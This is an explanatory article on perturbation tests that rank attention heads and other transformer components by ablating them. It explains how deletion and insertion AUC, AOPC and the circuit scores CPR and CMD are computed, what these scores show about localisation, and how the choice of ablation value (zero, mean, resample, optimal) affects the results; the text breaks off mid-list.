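# Perturbation tests for rankings of model components: how the AUC score is built and what it shows about localisation

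## What is a perturbation test of a component ranking?

A perturbation test of a component ranking checks how well the ranking orders a neural network's internal parts by their importance for a task. Researchers disable the parts one after another, starting with the one ranked most important, and record how well the network still performs. If the ranking is good, performance should collapse early, because the parts that matter most are disabled first. A perturbation curve plots performance against the share of parts removed. The area under that curve (AUC) condenses it into one number, so researchers can compare rankings.

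The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Much work in the field starts by asking where in a model a behaviour comes from, usually by giving each part a score. Many scoring methods need little compute but are indirect. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that a part with a large activation is not necessarily a part the model needs. Removing the part is one way to test whether the model needs it.

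### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position. These vectors make up the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

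Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position available to it, takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

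To say that a head "writes" into the stream is to say that it contributes one term to a sum. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give the formula for the attention part of a layer, leaving out the MLP and a normalisation step:

$$r^{l+1} = r^l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h^l \, o_h^l$$

Here $r^l$ is the stream before layer $l$, $o_h^l$ is the output of head $h$, $W_h^l$ is the matrix that converts this output into the format of the stream, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. Because the layer sums the heads' contributions, an experimenter can remove one term without changing the others in that layer. But later layers read the altered stream, so removing an early head changes the input to every head in those layers.

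A component is any part of a model that an experimenter can remove or replace on its own. Most of the studies discussed here use attention heads, and some use neurons or the connections between parts. The number of heads has grown as models have grown, from 144 in the base version of BERT, a language model from 2018, to 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B.

### The test in four steps

For example, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two short sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a rule, either ABA or ABB, and had it complete a third. The intact model was correct 95% of the time.

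1. Score every component. Yang and colleagues copied the output of a head from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and measured how far the model's answer moved. This is causal mediation, one of several scoring methods.
2. Rank the components by score, highest first.
3. Remove them cumulatively in that order: the top head, then the top two, then the top three, through to the last head in the model. Removal here means ablation, the replacement of a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average. A head that has gone stays gone.
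4. Measure the task after each removal. Yang and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, on 20 prompts that did not overlap with the prompts used for scoring.

They ran the test for three rankings, one for each kind of head in their proposed mechanism. Each time, the probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero. As a control, they replaced each head on the removal list with the lowest-scoring head from the same layer. In the control, they had to remove almost all the attention heads before the model failed in the same way.

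*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) writes $\pi$ for an order of removal and $\mathcal{A}_k^{\pi}$ for the first $k$ heads in that order. The perturbation curve plots the model's accuracy without $\mathcal{A}_k^{\pi}$ as $k$ increases. The model, the test questions and the kind of ablation are the same for every curve. Only the order differs, so a gap between two curves comes from the order, apart from sampling noise.

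The details of step 3 vary between studies. For instance, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces each head's activation with a mean activation just before the matrix that writes the head's output into the stream. It also removes random sets of heads for comparison, using three sets for one performance measure and sixteen for another.

The procedure above is a deletion test. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts with every component ablated and restores them, highest-ranked first, so a fast rise is evidence for the ranking.

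### Steep curves and flat curves

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) provides one of each, from the same model and task. The model had to complete an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, by choosing from four options, so chance accuracy was 25%. Llama-3.1-70B started with a base accuracy of 71.5%.

Accuracy fell steeply when the researchers removed heads in order of their causal effect on the answer. It was below chance after 125 heads (2.4% of the total) and zero after 800. They also ranked heads by how closely their attention matched a "novelty" profile, in which a head attends mainly to the odd symbol out. When they removed heads in that order, the accuracy curve was flat, and the model still answered 63.5% of the questions correctly with 800 heads gone.

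Removing 800 heads at random took the median accuracy below 50%, so the novelty heads mattered less than randomly chosen heads. Without the random runs, a reader might have taken the eight-point loss as evidence that the novelty heads contribute to the task. But the flat curve does not prove that they contribute nothing, because, as Pinier and colleagues note, small effects may reflect other heads making overlapping contributions.

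Two curves for the same model also share their end points. Both start at the model's base accuracy, with no heads removed, and end at its accuracy with all heads removed. The ranking affects only the path between these points. The area under the curve therefore depends partly on the model's base accuracy, which is the same for every ranking.

### From pixels to attention heads

The test began as a way to check explanations of image classifiers. These explanations are often heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered for a decision, and there were several competing methods for making them. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed treating a heatmap as a ranking of locations in the image. They replaced up to 100 small square regions, about 16% of the image, with random values, starting with the most relevant,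 and tracked the classifier's score for its original prediction as they did so. They summarised the result as the area over the curve, where a larger area meant a better heatmap.

They also included a random order as a baseline. On one of three image collections, heatmaps from a gradient-based method did worse than random removal. The paper also contains an early warning that the quality of a heatmap depends on how good the classifier is, as well as on the method that draws the map.

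*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the names now in use for the two versions of the test, deletion and insertion, and the summary now in use, the area under the curve. The deletion metric tracks the probability of a class as important pixels are removed, so a small area is good. The insertion metric starts from a blurred image and restores the important pixels first, so a large area is good.

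Perturbation tests moved from pixels to components through research on efficiency. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, asked how many attention heads a trained model could do without. They gave each head a switch set to 1 or 0, and first turned heads off one at a time. In the encoder of a translation model, this made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those the translations improved. They then scored all heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each switch, and removed them in steps of 10%. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads, and BERT 40%, before performance fell noticeably, but beyond that it fell sharply.

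Michel and colleagues removed the least important heads first because they wanted smaller and faster models. With this order, a long flat stretch in the curve indicates a good ranking, which is the reverse of a deletion test. The removal order therefore matters when comparing areas under the curve from different papers.

Moving from pixels to model components changed what the test evaluates. Deleting pixels from an input tests an explanation of one prediction. Deleting heads changes the model rather than the input, and researchers usually average the result over a set of test questions. That result supports or undermines a claim about how the model performs a task.

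### Four claims under one name

That claim usually goes by the name of localisation: a behaviour depends on a small, identifiable set of components. The word covers several claims, however, and they need different evidence. Research on input explanations has run into the same difficulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts in part to what each test takes an explanation to claim about the model. For component rankings, four claims need to be kept apart:

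- Ordering: components higher in the ranking have larger effects on the task than components further down.
- Concentration: a few components carry most of the effect.
- Specificity: those components serve this task in particular, and other abilities of the model depend on them much less.
- Storage: the knowledge behind the behaviour sits in those components, and a person who wants to change it can edit it there.

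A perturbation test gives direct evidence about how well a ranking orders components by their effect on a task, and about how concentrated that effect is in a few components. Showing that those components are specific to the task, or that they store the information it uses, requires more evidence than a curve for a single task.

A perturbation test checks a ranking by removing components in different orders and comparing the results. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* does this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One run starts with the heads that the paper's measure classes as combining information, another starts from the opposite end of the ranking, and a third follows a random order. If the ranking carries information about effects, the three curves should separate. However, the test uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Gomez, Fréour and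 Mouchère (2022) showed this for images in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, where heatmaps that looked very different received identical AUCs because they ranked the pixels in the same order. A good AUC can therefore support the claim that one head matters more than another, but not that it matters three times as much, even if its score is three times as high.

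An accurate ranking of heads does not show that a capability is concentrated in a few of them. If a thousand heads contributed almost equally, removing them in perfect order would still lower performance only gradually. The earlier the curve collapses, the more concentrated the capability is. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K by an average of about 41%. Removing five random heads lowered it by an average of about 6%, with a spread almost as large as that average. This is strong evidence that the model cannot do well on these problems without the five selected heads.

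The ablation result is weaker evidence that the five heads are the whole mechanism. Ablation identifies necessary components, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out, but it does not show whether they are sufficient or whether the search has found all the relevant ones. Yang and colleagues describe their heads as both necessary and sufficient, but by "sufficient" they mean that changing the heads' outputs shifts the model's answer in the predicted way. An insertion test has a stricter requirement, that the heads perform the task with everything else ablated.

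To test whether the components are specific to one task, the experimenter has to remove them and measure performance on other tasks. The five heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass this kind of test, because removing them lowered performance on general tasks by only about 1%. But removing them also lowered performance on plain arithmetic by about 60%, more than on GSM8K, so the heads may serve calculation rather than mathematical word problems in particular. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on a second dataset for the same kind of task, and found that the effects on the two datasets correlated above 0.5. This shows that the important heads stay important when the texts change, but not that they are specific to the task, since a head that every task relies on would give the same result.

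The claim that a component stores a fact matters most in practice, because knowledge editing is one of the uses that Barez and colleagues consider for mechanistic work. It is also the claim furthest from what a deletion curve measures. A head may only carry a fact from the position where an earlier layer produced it to the position where the model answers. Ablating that head would ruin performance even though the fact is stored elsewhere.

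A successful edit at selected components does not show that the behaviour is localised there. Wang and Veitch chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers, and searched for the best possible edit at those heads. The resulting edit made the model about as truthful as training that adjusted the attention outputs in every layer. The same search at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five were as effective, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

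## How is the AUC computed, and which parts of the curve count most?

Let $a(k)$ be the model's performance after the experimenter has removed a share $k$ of its components. The share runs from 0 (the intact model) to 1 (everything ablated). The AUC is the integral of this curve, and in practice researchers approximate it from measurements at a limited number of shares $k_0 < k_1 < \dots < k_n$:

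$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 a(k)\,dk \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a(k_{i-1}) + a(k_i)}{2}\,(k_i - k_{i-1})$$

The sum is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips underneath. Each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights. Because $k$ runs from 0 to 1, the total area equals the average performance over the whole course of removal. A model that stayed at 80% accuracy throughout would have an area of 80.

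### A model with five heads

Suppose a model has five attention heads and answers 80% of the test questions correctly. The table gives invented accuracies for removing the heads in four different orders.

| Heads removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 80 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ranking B | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Random order (average) | 80 | 70 | 55 | 35 | 15 | 0 | 43 |
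| Ranking A, least important first | 80 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 60 |

Each strip is 0.2 wide. For ranking A, the average heights of the strips are 55, 25, 15, 5 and 0, which add up to 100, so the area is 20. The random order gives an area of 43. A lower area means that accuracy fell earlier, so ranking A is much better than chance.

Ranking B also has an area of 20, but its curve has a different shape. Removing its first head lowers accuracy by only 20 points, and removing the second takes accuracy to zero. With ranking A, one head accounts for most of the drop, and accuracy does not reach zero until four heads have been removed. Ranking B's curve would support a claim that two heads are indispensable, while ranking A's would support a claim that a single head matters most. The area does not distinguish between these cases, which is a reason to publish the curve too.

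The tie also depends on where the experimenter measures. With measurements only at 0, 2, 4 and 5 removed heads, the same two curves would have areas of 24 for ranking A and 16 for ranking B. The straight line from 80 to 20 lies above the sharp early fall in ranking A, while the line from 80 to 0 lies below the high point of 60 in ranking B. Coarse steps are therefore a problem where the curve bends most, which for a good ranking is usually near the start.

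### Areas with opposite signs

The area under a deletion curve is only one of several scores in use. Samek and colleagues reported the area over the curve, which is the average loss of performance. In the form that Shanklin and colleagues give, leaving out the averages over images and over random replacement values, it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{j=0}^{L}\left[s(x) - s(x^{(j)})\right]$$

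where $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for the intact image and $s(x^{(j)})$ is its score after $j$ of $L$ steps. For ranking A, the losses are 0, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 80 points, with a mean of 56.7. Subtracting the deletion area from the starting accuracy gives 60. The results differ because a plain mean counts the first and last measurements in full, whereas the trapezoid rule gives them half weight.

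In an insertion test, by contrast, a large area is good. For heads, restoring the top two of five produces the same model as removing the bottom three, if the ablation is the same. The insertion curve is therefore the least-important-first deletion curve read from right to left, and both have an area of 60 in the example. In image research the two tests can differ because, as Gomez and colleagues describe them, deletion blacks out regions while insertion starts from a blurred picture.

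Samek and colleagues also proposed measuring the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant regions first and one for removing the most relevant first. They described this area as an indicator of the heatmap, the classifier, and the method of perturbing the image, so a large area does not reflect the quality of the ranking alone.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, used the difference to compare explanations of Mamba models, a family of sequence models built differently from transformers. They perturbed input features rather than heads. With $F$ for deletion, $I$ for insertion, MoRF for "most relevant first" and LeRF for "least relevant first", their scores are

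$$\Delta A^F = A^F_{\text{LeRF}} - A^F_{\text{MoRF}}, \qquad \Delta A^I = A^I_{\text{MoRF}} - A^I_{\text{LeRF}}$$

(The paper prints the superscript $F$ throughout the second formula. This must be a mistake, because it would make the second formula the negative of the first, and higher is supposed to be better for both.) A random ranking has an expected difference of zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order. Neither area alone has such a natural zero point.

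| Score in the five-head example | Ranking A | Random order | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | 20 | 43 | lower |
| Area over the deletion curve | 60 | 37 | higher |
| Insertion area | 60 | 43 | higher |
| Least-first area minus most-first area | 40 | 0 | higher |

The last column holds for accuracy and any other measure where higher is better. With an error measure, every sign flips. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of difference for several measures of Llama-3.1-8B's answers when words of the input text are hidden from the model. For the paper's own method, the difference was +0.315 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the new answer and the original, and −0.118 on perplexity, which rises as the model becomes less certain of a text. Both results favour the method. Comparing areas across papers therefore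 requires checking the performance measure as well as the order of removal.

### Two scores for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adapted the insertion test to circuits. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common set of tasks and models for comparing methods. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The benchmark measures its size in edges, the connections along which one component's output reaches another. To test a circuit $\mathcal{C}$, the experimenter ablates everything outside it, using the values that those parts take on a counterfactual input, which is an altered version of the prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

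$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The performance measure $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to the counterfactual input, where logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The numerator is the circuit's gain in $m$ over the fully ablated model, and the denominator is the full model's gain over the same baseline. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit performs no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that its logit difference equals the full model's.

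Two areas summarise faithfulness over all circuit sizes. In these formulas $k$ is the share of edges kept, so the horizontal axis runs in the opposite direction from that of a deletion test:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\right|dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and zero is ideal.

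The scores differ in how they treat components that work against the correct answer. A circuit without these components can favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which pushes $f$ above 1. This raises CPR but makes CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind it, including the parts that hinder it. CMD better fits the claim that a small circuit reproduces the model, since a circuit with $f$ above 1 does not match the model's behaviour.

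CPR can exceed 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition on the same benchmark, reports a CPR of 3.20 for one gradient-based method on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The method's CMD on the same task and model is 0.04, close to perfect.

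These two numbers cannot describe a single curve, since an average faithfulness of 3.20 means the average distance from 1 is at least 2.20. The reason is that the benchmark's code, as *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) points out, ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD. An edge with a strongly negative score comes last in the CPR ranking and near the top in the CMD ranking. One method's CPR and CMD may therefore be based on two different series of circuits.

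### The weight of the large circuits

On a linear axis, every percentage point of circuit size counts equally. The stretch from 20% to 100% of the edges takes up 80% of the axis, so it supplies about 80% of the area if faithfulness is near 1 throughout. But a circuit with half of a model's edges is hardly a small, identifiable set. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object in *Slaying the Hydra* that the step from 1% to 2% has the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour.

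The benchmark also has few measurements in this large region. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges. Under the trapezoid rule, the seven sizes up to 10% together have about 15% of the weight. The measurement at 20% of the edges has 20% of the weight, the one at 50% has 40%, and the one at 100% has 25%. The last measurement is the same for every ranking, because the circuit is then the full model and its faithfulness is 1 by definition.

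Suppose a random ranking produces circuits that recover nothing at any size up to 50%. The trapezoid rule still draws a straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100%, and the triangle under that line has an area of 0.25. CPR is then 0.25 and CMD about 0.75. Published scores for random rankings are close to these values. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists random CPR scores from 0.25 to 0.32, and Mueller and colleagues list random CMD scores from 0.68 to 0.75. A CPR of 0.26 is no better than chance, even though the scale appears to start at zero.

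Differences between good methods, however, shrink in the score. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 below 0.5% of the edges and 1 from there on, while another's make the same jump at 10%. The second method needs a circuit twenty times as large. On the benchmark's ten sizes, their CPR scores would be about 1.00 and 0.93, and their CMD scores 0.00 and 0.07. This difference in circuit size matters most for a question about localisation, but it changes each score by only about 0.07.

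### Logarithmic axes and truncated curves

One remedy is to plot circuit size on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. If the axis runs from 0.1% to 100%, the step from 1% to 2% covers 10% of its width and the step from 50% to 51% about 0.3%. The two imaginary methods would then have areas of 0.83 and 0.38 of the maximum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a similar summary, the circuit recognition score, which gives more weight to effects that small circuits achieve. They compare two faithfulness curves for Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement, one that rises early and one that rises late and overshoots. The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, while the early one scores better on the new measure.

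They apply the same summary to a deletion test, with a normalised measure that they call "kill":

$$\text{Kill}(\ell) = \frac{\text{intact performance} - \text{performance without the top } \ell \text{ components}}{\text{intact performance} - \text{performance with all candidates ablated}}$$

Kill reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate component. It therefore measures whether the circuit is necessary, while faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient.

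A logarithmic axis must start above zero, because zero has no logarithm, and the starting point affects the area. If the axis started at 1% instead of 0.1%, the area for the method that needs 10% of the edges would rise from 0.38 to 0.58 without any change in its circuits. The smallest possible circuit also varies between models. One head is 0.7% of the heads in a model with 144, but 0.02% in a model with 5,120. Areas computed from different starting points are not directly comparable, so a study that uses a logarithmic axis should report where it starts.

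Even with the axis fixed, which of two models has the smaller circuit can depend on whether the researcher wants the best average over all sizes or the smallest circuit that is good enough. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one, plotting faithfulness against the number of edges on a logarithmic axis. The standard model has the larger area because its curve is higher in the steep middle part, between about 64 and 512 edges. Both models reach 85% faithfulness at the same number of edges. Beyond that point the standard model's curve flattens, and the adversarially trained model needs substantially fewer edges to reach 90% and 95%. The paper treats subgraphs below 85% as too unfaithful to count as circuits, and on that view much of the standard model's lead comes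 from a region that should not count.

Another remedy is to stop early. Lan and colleagues hid 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the input tokens and computed

$$\text{AUC}_{20} = \frac{1}{0.20}\int_0^{0.20} c(s)\,ds$$

where $c(s)$ is performance at share $s$, divided by the performance with nothing hidden. Dividing the integral by 0.20 turns the area back into an average, so that a curve with no loss has a value of 1. Without this step, the largest possible area for such a curve would be 0.20. A truncated area says nothing about the remaining 80% of the tokens, which is acceptable if the claim concerns only the most important ones.

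Pinier and colleagues scored rankings of attention heads over only the first 30% of heads removed. For each of 17 models, they took the accuracy after each removal, subtracted the average accuracy after removing equally many random heads, and averaged the differences. Negative values mean more damage than random removal. When they removed heads in order of their causal effect, the extra damage peaked at 42.6 percentage points, with 12.5% of the heads removed. When they ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled human brain recordings, it peaked at 12.8 points, with 24.5% removed. A cut-off at 20% would have missed the second peak but not the first, so the choice of cut-off can change the measured gap between two rankings.

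The comparison in the five-head example also depends on the cut-off. Over the full range, rankings A and B tie at 20. If the experimenter stops after two heads and divides the area by 0.4, ranking A scores 40 and ranking B scores 50, so ranking A does better. But removing ranking A's top two heads leaves the model with 20% accuracy, while removing ranking B's top two leaves it with none. It helps if researchers fix the cut-off before they see the curves, or report results for several cut-offs.

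### What the area leaves out of a ranking

Whatever the axis, the area depends only on the order of the scores, so we can compare methods whose scores have different units, such as attention weights and gradients. A claim about the size of an effect needs a different test.

Gomez and colleagues proposed a complementary measure for this purpose. They recorded how much the classifier's output fell at each step of a deletion test, and correlated these falls with the scores of the regions removed. For the five heatmap methods they applied to one standard image classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. In the insertion version, they were all slightly negative. Achieving a low area is therefore different from producing well-calibrated scores. The same calculation would work for heads, though the fall at each step also depends on which heads have already been removed.

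Two studies with identical edge scores can produce different circuits, and therefore different areas under the curve, if they select edges differently. A set of top-scoring edges may include some that connect to nothing else in the set. As *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* explains, one common procedure therefore starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges that feed into components already selected. The paper replaces this procedure with an optimisation over the whole set of edges.

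### AUC and AUROC

AUC has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). That curve plots the share of class members that a classifier finds against the share of non-members that it wrongly includes, as the inclusion threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Computing AUROC does not require removing anything from the model.

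A study of attention heads can involve both meanings of AUC. In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 48 heads on 40 tabular datasets. They removed heads from most to least important, in reverse order and at random, and plotted "AUC" against the number of heads removed. This "AUC" is the classifier's AUROC on test data, which is the height of the perturbation curve rather than the area under it. They compared the curves after 10, 20, 30 and 40 removals, and in 116 of the 160 comparisons the model kept the highest AUROC when the least important heads were removed first.

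The area under a curve like this could also be computed, giving an AUC of AUROC values. A classifier that has lost all its ability has an AUROC of about 0.5 instead of zero, so the area would be about 0.5 even if perturbing the first head in the ranking destroyed the classifier.

Circuit research also uses AUROC to check a ranking against a known answer. Mueller and colleagues trained one model to implement a circuit they had designed, so they knew which edges belonged to it, and they report the AUROC of each method's edge scores for that model. Random scores gave an AUROC of 0.44, near the 0.5 expected from guessing. A high value here means that the method found the circuit's edges, which is different from finding edges that keep performance high.

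*PAHQ* (2025), which proposes a faster way to search for circuits, describes AUROC over edges as a measure of faithfulness, but it also gives a reason to distinguish the two. It cites earlier work by Hanna and colleagues in which circuits that shared 90% of their components with a human-made reference circuit had a faithfulness of only 51%, or even 0%. A few missing components can break a circuit that otherwise matches the reference. AUROC over edges gives a missing edge the same weight whether or not the circuit can work without it, whereas a perturbation curve reflects the resulting loss of performance.

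## What does it mean to remove a component?

Removing a component from a trained model means replacing its output with another value, because later layers always read some vector from the residual stream. The experimenter has to choose that value. The choice can move every point of a perturbation curve except the first, and it changes what the test measures.

### Four replacement values

Let $o(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$, and let $M(x)$ be the intact model's output. Let $M(x; c)$ be the model's output when the experimenter replaces $o(x)$ with $c$ and runs the rest of the model as usual. The four main kinds of ablation differ only in $c$.

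| Ablation | Replacement $c$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How well does the model do with no contribution from the component at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[o(x')]$ | How much does the task depend on the way the component's output varies between prompts? |
| Resample | $o(x')$ for a random other prompt $x'$ | How well does the model do when the component's output belongs to a different prompt? |
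| Optimal | $\arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_x\, L(M(x;c), M(x))$ | How well could the model do if the component's output had to be the same for every prompt? |

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts for the task, and the loss $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's.

Suppose a head outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and both are equally common. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation sets it to 10, and resampling sets it to 9 or 11 at random. Optimal ablation uses whichever number does the least harm, which depends on what the later layers do with it.

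### Why zero is not neutral

In the example, the head never produces a number near 0. The later layers developed during training alongside inputs of 9 and 11, and there is no reason why they should treat 0 as a sign that information is missing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference clear by splitting a head's output into two parts:

$$o(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

The first part, $\mu$, is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on this prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both parts. In the example, $\mu$ is 10 and the deviation is 1 in either direction, so zero ablation changes the output by about 10 to remove a deviation of 1. If performance then drops sharply, the experimenter cannot tell whether the model needed the information about the subject's grammatical number or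 only the constant 10.

Sometimes researchers want to study the part of a component's output that is constant across prompts. In the IOI task, for example, the correct answer is always a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all. It recommends mean ablation for the narrower question of how the model picks the right name, because mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts.

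More broadly, an ablation can put the model in a state that never arises in normal use, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works. This is called the off-distribution problem. Mean ablation has it too, since the head in the example never produces a 10 either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but repeats earlier objections to it, including that it can have unpredictable effects on measured performance.

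With resampling, every replacement is a value that the component really produces, but its combination with the other components' values may still be new. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every intervention creates a combination that the model never produces by itself. The important question is how much of the measured damage comes from this unusual state and how much from the lost information.

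### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson call these two sources of damage "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion removes information about the current prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which either makes the model respond as if to a different prompt or conflicts with what the remaining components compute.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The second method makes the same component look far more important.

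The result of resampling therefore depends on the choice of the other prompt. Miller and colleagues tested this on a task in which Pythia-2.8B has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with mean values, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they resampled, its accuracy was 0%, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model gave that athlete's sport. A deletion curve for this task would end at about 33% with mean ablation and at 0% with resampling, whatever the ranking.

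Counterfactual ablation is a form of resampling in which the experimenter chooses a closely matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. The MIB benchmark uses such replacements. Matching reduces conflicts with the rest of the model, but someone has to design suitable pairs for every task. Li and Janson class it as only a partial ablation, since the replacement still depends on the current prompt and may reveal information about it.

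### The constant that does the least harm

Optimal ablation tries to minimise spoofing by using the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. Any replacement that is independent of the prompt is a constant drawn from some distribution. Zero ablation always uses 0, mean ablation always uses the mean, and resample ablation uses a random value from another prompt. The expected loss of each method is an average over the constants it draws, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess loss to spoofing, because the best constant contains no more information about the prompt than the others do.

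There is no formula for this constant, so they started from the mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. They then measured the loss from ablating each of 156 components of GPT-2 small (144 heads and 12 MLPs) on the IOI task.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
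| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero would have avoided almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The mean would be the best constant if the rest of the model responded linearly to the component and the loss were a squared distance, but transformers are far from linear.

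Optimal ablation can still leave some spoofing, since there may be no value that later layers treat as uninformative. Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may also bring out mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. Perturbation curves also take a lot of computation with this method, because the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are missing. A curve with twenty points therefore needs about twenty optimisations for each ranking.

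### Before the output projection

Where the replacement is made matters as much as its value. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head computes 64 numbers at every position. The software joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. The result is another list of 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. Each number in this second list can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

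To remove the third head, the experimenter has to replace entries 129 to 192 of the list before the projection. Replacing the same entries after the projection removes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the third head's in place. The list has the same length before and after the projection, so the wrong version runs without an error message. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and showed that it changes which heads look important.

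Li and Janson give another reason for working before the projection. A constant optimised after the projection could push the stream in directions the head cannot write in.

### How far circuit scores move

Miller and colleagues gave an early and systematic warning that such details affect published results. They list six choices that define an ablation:

- the level of detail, such as heads or single neurons;
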